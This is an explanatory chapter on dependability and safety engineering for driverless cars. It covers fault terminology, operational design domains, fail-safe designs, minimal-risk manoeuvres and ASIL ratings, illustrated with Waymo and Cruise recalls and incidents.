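# Dependability and safety engineering for self-driving cars

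## The vocabulary of dependability and the parts of a self-driving car

Dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The term covers properties that people don't distinguish in everyday speech, such as how rarely a system breaks down, how easily someone can repair it, and whether it injures anybody. Safety engineers focus on injury and damage. They look for ways a system could cause harm, reduce the risk, and collect evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

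Dependability and safety engineering both took shape around computers in places such as aircraft, nuclear plants and telephone exchanges. Designers could mostly specify what the machine ought to do, and trained staff ran it. By contrast, a self-driving car moves through public streets among people who never agreed to take part, has nobody at the wheel, and runs software that learned much of its behaviour from examples rather than written rules. Engineers still use the older vocabulary, and much of it comes from a single paper. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave fault, error, failure and related terms their usual definitions, after committee work that had begun in 1980.

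### Driver assistance and driverless cars

People use "self-driving" for two different products. In a car with driver assistance, software may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects it. A driverless car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does the whole task of driving while it is on, and no such person. The usual scale, from the engineering society SAE International, puts supervised assistance of this kind at Level 2 and driverless taxis at Level 4. (A Level 4 car still drives only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather for which its makers designed it.)

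A manufacturer can rely on a supervising driver as a safety mechanism. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a driving automation system that has repeatedly run into stopped and crossing vehicles, with several deaths. The manufacturer's position is that drivers are supposed to avoid those situations themselves. The maker of a driverless car cannot give that answer. The automated system must even determine when fog has become too thick to continue, which a pilot or driver would ordinarily judge.

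*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, calls the gradual improvement of a Level 2 product into a driverless one "a false summit". One reason it gives is that human supervisors smooth over awkward situations without noticing. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because when a driver brakes early, the record doesn't include the event that the software would have had to handle.

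### The parts of the car

Engineers usually divide the driving task into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with remote staff in support. This section uses Waymo's system as an example because the company has published a fairly full account of it. Other companies build their systems differently, and outsiders cannot check much of Waymo's description.

Waymo (2024) announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with this system in February 2026. A lidar measures distance and shape by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Cameras add information that lidar lacks, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view.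 Waymo also gives the car a detailed map, made beforehand, as another input.

Perception software turns these measurements into a description of the surroundings, such as the position and speed of a cyclist or the location of a kerb. The description is always partly a guess because, as Koopman and Widen point out, not every radar pulse produces a return, and one object can hide another. Prediction software then estimates where each road user is likely to be over the next few seconds, and planning software picks a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point on it. Control software converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Control is the most traditional part, since engineers can usually derive it from the equations of vehicle motion.

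Remote assistance is help from a person in an operations centre when the car is stuck, for example by confirming that a lane is closed. It depends on a mobile network and on somebody being free. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) covers both remote assistance and remote operation where either can lead to a hazard.

Most of the software that turns sensor data into a trajectory is learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Another network uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories. A separate validation layer on board checks each trajectory before the car follows it. This layer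 applies fixed limits from physics and traffic law, but Waymo describes it as AI-based too.

The boundaries between perception, prediction and planning have also become less sharp than the list suggests. Waymo's networks pass each other explicit objects, such as vehicles and lanes, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a human reader cannot interpret. Some competitors go further and use a single "end-to-end" network to turn sensor data into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, objects that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He is criticising rivals, but anyone can verify one advantage of explicit objects, which is that an engineer can check after a near miss whether the software had registered the pedestrian.

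Training is what gives a learned component its behaviour. Write the network as f(x, θ), where x is the sensor data and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. For each of N examples the developers have a desired answer yᵢ, say "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". A function L measures how far the network's answer lies from the desired one, and the training procedure changes θ in small steps so as to reduce the average

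(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ).

The training examples and L define the requirement for recognising a pedestrian, in place of a written rule. The trained model performs well on average over data like the training data, but this does not guarantee that it will recognise any particular person in the road. Waymo also trains its driving software by reinforcement learning, in which the software acts in a simulator and a score rewards or penalises the result. In addition, it trains large "teacher" networks that are too slow for the car, then trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce what they do, so the model on board has learned partly from another model.

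### A taxi at night

UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards body, lists among the questions that makers of autonomous vehicles must answer what happens when a pedestrian enters the roadway unexpectedly. A simple version of that case makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A driverless taxi travels along a city street at night at 40 km/h, which is 11.1 m/s, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead. Between the moment when the sensors have a usable view of her and the moment when the brakes take hold, 0.5 seconds pass. The car then slows at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

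d = vt + v²/2a = 11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1²/(2 × 6) ≈ 5.6 + 10.3 ≈ 16 m,

and it comes to rest after a little under 2.4 seconds. These are round figures and describe no particular product.

If the delay grows from half a second to a full second, the car needs more than 21 metres to stop. If the car gets a usable view of her only from 12 metres away, it is still doing about 24 km/h when it reaches her. A sensor range of 500 metres does not help while she stands behind a parked van, and helps little if the software classifies her as a signpost. Remote assistance cannot help either, because nobody in an operations centre could understand the scene and respond within 2.4 seconds.

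### Service, failure, error and fault

Avižienis and colleagues define a system's service as the behaviour its users perceive. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. The taxi fails, for example, if it drives on towards the pedestrian when it should have stopped. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

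Suppose a technician refits one of the taxi's cameras two degrees out of line. The misalignment is a fault. Engineers call it dormant while the taxi is parked in the depot, where it has no effect, and active once the software uses that camera to locate something. At 20 metres, two degrees shift an object's measured position sideways by 0.7 metres, enough to place the pedestrian on the pavement when she has already stepped off it. The wrong position in the computer's memory is the error. If the planning software relies on that position and the taxi brakes too late, the taxi has failed.

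Many errors never cause a failure. The lidar may supply the correct position and outweigh the camera, or the pedestrian may turn back, so that the wrong value makes no difference. The chain also repeats from one component to the next. When perception delivers a wrong position, it has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the planner. If the cause lies in what a network learned during training, there may be no physical defect, such as a bent bracket, to identify. The definition of a fault partly allows for this because it refers only to a judged or supposed cause, and two investigators may reasonably settle on different ones, such as the technician or the missing check at the depot gate.

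Avižienis and colleagues count service as incorrect if it breaks the specification, or if the specification didn't properly describe what the system was for. If the specification covers only pedestrians on marked crossings, a car that hits someone crossing elsewhere has met its specification and still failed. Avižienis and colleagues concede that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, from the consequences, and may dispute them. Inadequate specifications are an occasional problem for banking systems but a constant one for self-driving cars, because no one can list in advance everything that may turn up on an open road.

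### Reliable is not the same as safe

The 2004 taxonomy gives dependability five attributes.

| Attribute | Definition | In the driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | A working car is there when a customer orders one |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The car completes its trips without breaking off |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | The car does not kill or maim anyone, on board or in the street |
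| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | Nobody has tampered with the software, and the map data are intact |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Technicians can realign a camera, and engineers can replace a network |

Security overlaps with these attributes because it combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. A system has each attribute only to some degree, and the attributes can conflict. Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example.

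A system can be reliable and still be unsafe. Koopman and Widen describe a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), against traffic law. Its developers had programmed it to do this, so greater reliability would only have made it roll through more stop signs. The case ended in a safety recall through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.

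The opposite case is the mass stranding, in which many robotaxis stop in the street at once. One well-known stranding followed a loss of communications, apparently caused by a concert overloading the mobile network in a nearby district. A stationary car won't run anyone over, but it doesn't get its passengers home either. It is also safe only in a narrow sense, because it can endanger people elsewhere by blocking a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, although no one has definitively shown that anyone was harmed.

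### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety standards define safety using the terms harm, hazard and risk. ISO's general guide for writers of these standards defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, restricts harm to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which for a car means a dangerous behaviour or state of the vehicle, such as failing to slow down. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

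*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pedestrian to show how the terms connect. A car could hit someone wherever cars and people share a street, but this possibility stays latent until the car behaves dangerously with a pedestrian nearby. The behaviour and the situation together make a hazardous event, which leads to harm unless someone or something controls it. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how much time the car spends in situations where that behaviour could cause harm, and how often someone or something prevents the harm.

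Suppose, using invented numbers, that the taxi meets 20 crossing pedestrians a night, that it fails to slow for one in 100,000 of them, and that half of those jump clear. The chance of a collision is 20 × 0.00001 × 0.5, or one in 10,000 per night. A single car would have one collision in about 27 years, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have one about every ten days. The severity of a collision depends mostly on speed, so a car that brakes to 24 km/h before impact poses a smaller risk than one that does not brake at all, even though both have failed.

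Two definitions of safety differ, although people often quote them as if they were interchangeable. Avižienis and colleagues (2004) define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and they call a failure catastrophic when its harm outweighs the benefit of the service by orders of magnitude. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. The first definition focuses on the worst outcomes, while the second also covers lesser harms, such as a broken wrist, and depends on a judgement about how likely the outcomes are. Under ISO 26262, a car can therefore be unsafe before it has hurt anyone, and a fleet can be safe even if one of its cars has killed someone.

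Nolte and colleagues call a notion of safety relative if it tolerates some remaining risk and absolute if it tolerates none. Engineers nearly always mean the relative notion, while dictionary definitions and much of the public's usage are closer to the absolute one. The engineers' choice is practical, because only a car that never moves carries no risk of running into someone, and a car driven cautiously enough to nearly eliminate that risk would be of little use as transport. People still disagree about who decides how much risk is unreasonable, and about whether physical harm is the right measure.

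### Four ways of dealing with faults

Avižienis and colleagues sort the methods of dependable design into four groups, which the misaligned camera can illustrate. Fault prevention keeps the fault from arising, for instance by using a bracket that fits only one way. Fault tolerance avoids a failure even though the fault may be present, for instance by also measuring the pedestrian's position with lidar. Fault removal finds and corrects the fault, as when a calibration check stops the car at the depot gate. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present or still to come and their likely consequences, for instance by counting how often cameras drift and working out how many late stops would follow.

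Fault prevention and fault tolerance improve the system, while fault removal and fault forecasting chiefly give people grounds for believing that it is good enough. For a driverless car, establishing those grounds can be harder than improving the system. In 2004, the four researchers wrote that there was no accepted probabilistic basis for evaluating safety with respect to accidental development faults, which include programming mistakes and, on any natural reading, gaps in training data. They noted that assessors therefore focused on how a system had been developed, and sometimes graded it on that basis.

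### The main standards

Much of the automotive rulebook follows that approach, and four documents come up throughout the field. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions, for example when the taxi's camera cuts out or a software defect delays its brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification has a gap or the technology has reached a limit, as when a working camera cannot pick out a dark coat against a dark street.

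*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for vehicle components that use AI, chiefly machine learning. UL 4600 currently covers products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use.

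## Setting where the car may drive and what it does when it cannot continue

Engineers must state how a driverless car will be used before anyone can argue that it is safe for that use. They do this by writing down the operational design domain, and later work depends on that document. The search for hazards covers what can happen inside the domain, and a million test kilometres on dry streets provide no evidence about how safely the car drives in snow.

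Airliners and tower cranes also have operating limits, such as a maximum crosswind for landing and a maximum wind speed for lifting. A trained person reads an instrument and stops the landing or lift when the reading is too high. In a driverless taxi, the software has to detect when conditions exceed the limits and stop the drive, often using the same cameras and lidars that fog or spray is degrading.

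### Writing the domain down

SAE International's definition allows for limits on geography, time of day, weather and features of the road or traffic. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary. It sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and road works), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and the quality of the data link) and dynamic elements (the other traffic and the car's own speed).

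A short extract for the example taxi might look like this, with invented figures.

| Condition | The taxi may drive with | How the system checks | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, no freeways | Map and measured position | The route planner finds no route |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Weather service, rain sensor | The current trip ends at reduced speed, and no new one starts |
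| Visibility | A pedestrian detectable at 40 m or more | Distance at which the sensors pick up mapped landmarks | The car slows, then pulls over if the distance keeps shrinking |
| Standing water | None across the lane | Weather service, map of low-lying roads, cameras and lidar | The car stops short of the water and turns back |
| Road works | Narrowed lanes, but no closed ones | Road authority's list of closures, cameras and lidar | The car stops before the first cone and requests remote assistance |
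| Data link | Gaps of up to 60 seconds | Monitor on board | The car pulls over at the next suitable place |

The visibility limit follows from the stopping distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with the same half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² as before, the taxi needs 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres to stop. A limit of 23 metres would leave it no time to respond to thickening fog, so the limit is set at 40 metres, which adds a margin of 17 metres. If the fog reduces the detection distance by a metre every second, the car has 17 seconds between crossing the limit and no longer being able to stop for a person it detects. In that time it can slow to 30 km/h, at which it needs only 10 metres to stop, and look for somewhere to pull over.

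Conditions also combine. A car that handles rain by day may not handle it at night on a street with glaring shop windows. Eight conditions with four levels each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. No company tests all of them, so some claims in the document always rest on judgement.

Some details of real operating domains are public. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for an expanded domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025. Waymo showed the Southern California area on a map, with the new part in lighter shading. A map boundary is the easiest kind of limit to enforce, because the route planner never has to plan a trip across it.

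### Detecting the limit from inside the car

Operators can enforce several of the limits in the table before the car sets off. A taxi whose map contains no freeways will not plan a route on one, even if its cameras are working poorly. Staff can also watch a weather radar and call cars in. Other limits depend on what the car detects as it drives, so the check can fail together with the function it is supposed to protect.

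If dirt on a lens blurs the picture, the software may find no pedestrian and treat the street as empty. Engineers therefore look for ways to check the sensors against something they already know. If the map shows a building façade 60 metres ahead and the lidar gets no return from it, the lidar's range has dropped, whatever the software detects in the rest of the scene. This check doesn't work for cones that a road crew put out an hour ago, because they aren't on the map and the software can't distinguish a missed cone from the absence of one.

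A restriction can also still apply when the car can no longer sense the evidence for it. In May 2026 a Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid him from its sensors. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the subsequent recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the taxi set off again once the way ahead was clear, although the officer had not signalled it to go. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo concluded that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command while something blocked its view of him. The company finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The same problem arises with lane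 closures, since a lane remains closed in the gap between two cones.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

In November 2025 Waymo added freeway trips to its service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways have few junctions and normally no pedestrians, but road crews close lanes and ramps, sometimes at short notice.

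*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall notice to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is the fullest record of the spring's failures. On 11 April one Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. The construction was planned, so information about it existed before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way.

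A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride that month his taxi passed construction signs and flashing lights and sped up. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a planning problem that better cameras would not fix. Planning software commonly compares candidate trajectories by adding up penalties. If it assigns a large penalty to staying behind a swerving lorry and a moderate one to crossing a line of cones, the car will cross the cones. An engineer could forbid crossing cones, but then the car could not enter an empty closed lane to escape a lorry that was about to hit it. The rule would therefore need exceptions,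 and the car would again depend on perception to detect when they apply.

The recall covered the 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, since it was in the software. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 8 June, and the company reported it on 12 June, according to an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026). In the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised to update the filing once it had deployed a remedy, and it updated the filing on 2 July.

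As part of the remedy, Waymo changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give higher priority to staying out of them, and slow the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned works in advance and made more remote assistance available. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

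At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers 290 metres in ten seconds, so remote assistance comes too late to prevent the entry, as it would for the pedestrian at night. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) makes the same point about sudden changes on fast roads. A remote operator can help only if the car has already slowed down, so the speed reduction in the June remedy was sensible even for a car with an uncertain estimate of its location.

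The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, citing the documents for recall 26E086. In the Associated Press report carried by The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman said three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. CBS News places that incident on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The dates would be compatible if those three cars are among the first eight events and separate from the three cars of 9 November, in which case the total would remain eleven.

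On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, as Rivers describes. A list of planned works would not have included this closure, because the police were creating it as they drove.

Waymo narrowed its scope of operation the same day. Its stated aim, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The events of 9 November happened three days later, again in lanes that crews had marked off with cones. Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and Tiền Phong reports that by 11 November the interim remedy covered all 4,488 recalled cars, which included both the fifth and sixth generations.

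Also on 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It made the order public the following Tuesday and noted that the new incidents came after the corrective actions of the spring. Before it reconsiders, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities but said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed the recalls for closed lanes and manual traffic control. As of 30 November, it had no final remedy for closed lanes.

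The change of 6 November and the restrictions that followed require different capabilities. A domain that includes freeways but excludes closed lanes can be enforced only if the operator knows of the closure beforehand or the car recognises it on arrival. Excluding freeways entirely requires only a correct map. Waymo ended up doing this because it could not enforce the narrower exclusion. The drawback is that the same trips now use streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

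Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn events, but that is weak reassurance. Even if each event had a 24% chance of a collision, all eleven would pass without one about one time in twenty (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also treats the events as independent, but they came in clusters, with five cars in one day in April, seven in May and three on 9 November. If the software in one car mishandles a closure, the same software in the next car to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. The published counts also leave out the closures that the cars handled properly, so people outside the company can tell that the problem persisted after a remedy but cannot calculate a failure rate.

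### Flooded roads

Waymo had gone through a similar sequence of events with floodwater that spring. On 20 April, an unoccupied car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially impassable water and proceeded at reduced speed. Some press reports said it drove in at about 40 mph, apparently confusing the speed limit with the car's speed. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

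Perception worked well enough in this case to detect the floodwater. The fault was in the response, because on faster roads the software might slow for such water without stopping. Waymo removed times and places with a higher risk of flooding from the approved scope the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. It then recalled 3,791 cars, and the recall defines the defective product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Waymo thus treated the operating limits as part of the product, and narrowing them as an interim repair.

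The repair soon failed. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company paused service across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, which cites a New York Times report. A weather control depends on somebody predicting which streets will flood and when.

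### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational designs

Engineers classify systems by what they do after part of them fails. A fail-safe system stops its service and enters a state where it can do no harm. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced service, perhaps more slowly or for a limited time. A fail-operational system continues its full service after a specified failure, usually any single one. Some writers also count fail-degraded systems as fail-operational.

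Railways are the clearest example of fail-safe design. On a conventional train, air pressure in a pipe along the carriages keeps the brakes released. If the pipe bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure falls and the brakes apply automatically. Stopping is usually safe because the signalling system keeps other trains out of that section of track. Railway operators have separate rules for exceptions, such as a train on fire in a tunnel. An airliner has no equivalent safe state in flight, so its flight controls must keep working after a failure.

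A road car falls between the two because it can stop within seconds but has no signalling system to keep the lane behind it clear. Suppose the example taxi broke down on a freeway just past a bend. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 114 metres to stop (44 while reacting and 70 while braking). If the bend hides the taxi until the driver is 80 metres away, a collision is likely unless the driver can swerve. Stopping is less dangerous on a quiet residential street, where the taxi would mainly be a nuisance.

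One car therefore combines these designs. If a side camera fails, the taxi might switch to degraded operation, finishing its trip at 30 km/h and avoiding turns that need that camera. If the main computer fails, a second computer must take over steering and braking at once, but only for long enough to reach a stopping place. Braking gently at 3 m/s², the taxi needs about 4 seconds and 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h. From 65 mph it needs nearly 10 seconds and 141 metres, and more if it first has to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. The backup equipment therefore has to do more on a freeway than in a city, because it has to drive for longer and at higher speed.

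### The minimal risk condition

When a self-driving car cannot or should not continue its trip, it brings itself to a stable, stopped condition to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International calls this the minimal risk condition, and engineers call the drive to that point a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car may stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb, or drive further to a car park.

"Minimal" is a comparison between the options that the car has left. In the notation of the previous section's risk calculations, the risk of an option a is

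R(a) = Σ pᵢ(a) × sᵢ,

where i runs over the ways in which people could come to harm, pᵢ(a) is the probability of each if the car chooses a, and sᵢ is its severity. The car should choose the option with the lowest total. In practice developers settle most of the choice in advance, with rules such as "after a minor fault, pull over". Those rules work as long as the car has correctly identified its situation. A car that has left its domain, or has just had a collision, is in a poor position to do that.

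### A pull-over with a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

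Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the crash, and their findings came out in January 2024. Exponent concluded that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after that kind of side impact, but would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the collision correctly. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs remained visible to one of the side cameras. The car made its final stop after detecting abnormal wheel movement, which it treated as a mechanical problem.

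In dependability terms, the wrong classification was an error and the drive to the kerb was the failure. Every step after the classification went as designed. Pulling out of traffic after a minor collision usually lowers the risk, but Exponent's engineers pointed out that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without finding out what. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the findings in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). One of his lessons is that the car must account for where an injured pedestrian is before it moves again.

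A calculation with invented numbers suggests how confident the software would have to be that nobody is under the car before pulling over. Suppose staying in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second collision with a severity of 10 on some scale, giving a risk of 0.01. Moving with a person underneath has a severity of 100, so if p is the probability that somebody is there, moving carries a risk of 100p, even if it is otherwise harmless. The two risks are equal at p = 0.0001, so pulling over is justified only if the software is more than 99.99% certain that nobody is there. On a freeway, less confidence would be enough, because a stationary car is much more likely to be hit again, which also endangers its passengers.

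The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November the company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after this type of collision.

In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked and struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child got up, walked to the kerb and later reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan contacted 911 and then directed the car to the side of the road. The car had blocked a lane for a few minutes, a minor disruption on a street by a school.

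### A power cut across the fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a blackout in San Francisco that left about 130,000 customers without power. Traffic lights went dark over a large part of the city, Waymo's remote agents could not keep up, and many of its cars stopped at junctions and stayed there. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's account, published a few days later, mentions no broken component in the cars. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California drivers must, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The blackout caused a burst of these requests, the agents fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment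 and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

Suppose 500 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes during a blackout and ask for confirmation at one signal in five. When all of them are moving, they send 50 requests a minute, but 20 agents who need 30 seconds per request can answer only 40. The backlog grows until about 100 cars are stopped, at which point the 400 still moving send 40 requests a minute. Each request then takes two and a half minutes on average, and the queue lasts until the blackout ends. A fleet of 400 or fewer would have almost no queue. A rule that is harmless in a small fleet can therefore cause delays once the fleet grows, even if the cars don't change.

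Waiting at a dark junction for a human opinion is cautious for a single taxi, but when a hundred taxis do it in the same hour, they cause a mass stranding, possibly in streets that fire engines need because of the same blackout. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event causes many supposedly separate units to fail together. Cruise had an earlier one in June 2022, when nearly 60 of its cars stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages reported by Wired. Stopping on loss of contact is a classic fail-safe rule, but in this case it caused a traffic jam.

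### Blocked fire engines and ambulances

The San Francisco Fire Department was among the first organisations to document how stationary robotaxis affect other people's safety. Its crews' reports, which are among the at least 55 cases mentioned earlier, described cars that stopped in front of fire stations, drove through emergency tape or came to rest among firefighters' hoses. In January 2023 firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to keep it from driving over hoses at a fire. The department also reported that in August of that year two stationary Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying that other vehicles had been able to pass.

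That dispute is typical of the evidence, because a crew can record that a car blocked its way and for how long, but seldom how the delay affected a patient. The problem has continued with newer fleets. On 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting on Sixth Street in Austin, a video showed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near the scene, according to the Dallas Observer. A risk assessment that counts only collisions involving the taxi omits such cases and will make stopping look safer than it is.

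California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the state's response, which lets local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone. Companies must then keep other cars out, and any car already inside must leave. A company that violates these rules can have its permit restricted or suspended. Because the company can put the zone on the map, cars outside don't need to recognise a fire or a police cordon themselves. Cars inside still have to drive out, and a person will need to move any car that has stopped because it cannot continue.

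## Finding the hazards

Once engineers have settled where the taxi may drive, they can start listing the ways it could hurt someone there. Under ISO 26262 they start from malfunctions, and under ISO 21448 from situations that the car handles badly even when nothing has malfunctioned. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They know of no method that can be relied on to find every hazard.

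### From a malfunction to an integrity level

The ISO 26262 procedure for finding hazards is called hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers take one function of the car and list the ways it could malfunction. For example, the taxi's brakes could fail to act, act too weakly or too late, or act when nothing is in the way. They then combine each malfunction with a driving situation, because the same brake failure can be dangerous in traffic but harmless in an empty depot. Each combination gets three ratings.

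| Rating | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity | S0 no injuries, S1 light to moderate, S2 severe but survival probable, S3 survival uncertain |
| Exposure to the situation | E1 very low probability, E2 low, E3 medium, E4 high |
| Controllability | C0 controllable in general, C1 simply controllable, C2 normally controllable, C3 difficult or impossible to control |

A lookup table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table's 36 cells, and adding up the digits in the three ratings gives the same results. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough and no ASIL applies.

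A driverless taxi could fail to brake for a pedestrian on a city street at 40 km/h. The pedestrian may not survive, so the severity is S3. The taxi meets people crossing on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4, and nobody on board can brake instead, so the controllability is C3. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. In a car whose driver can usually intervene, the same malfunction is rated C2 and therefore ASIL C. For comparison, Abbaspour and colleagues rate unintended airbag deployment ASIL D and the loss of both rear lights ASIL A.

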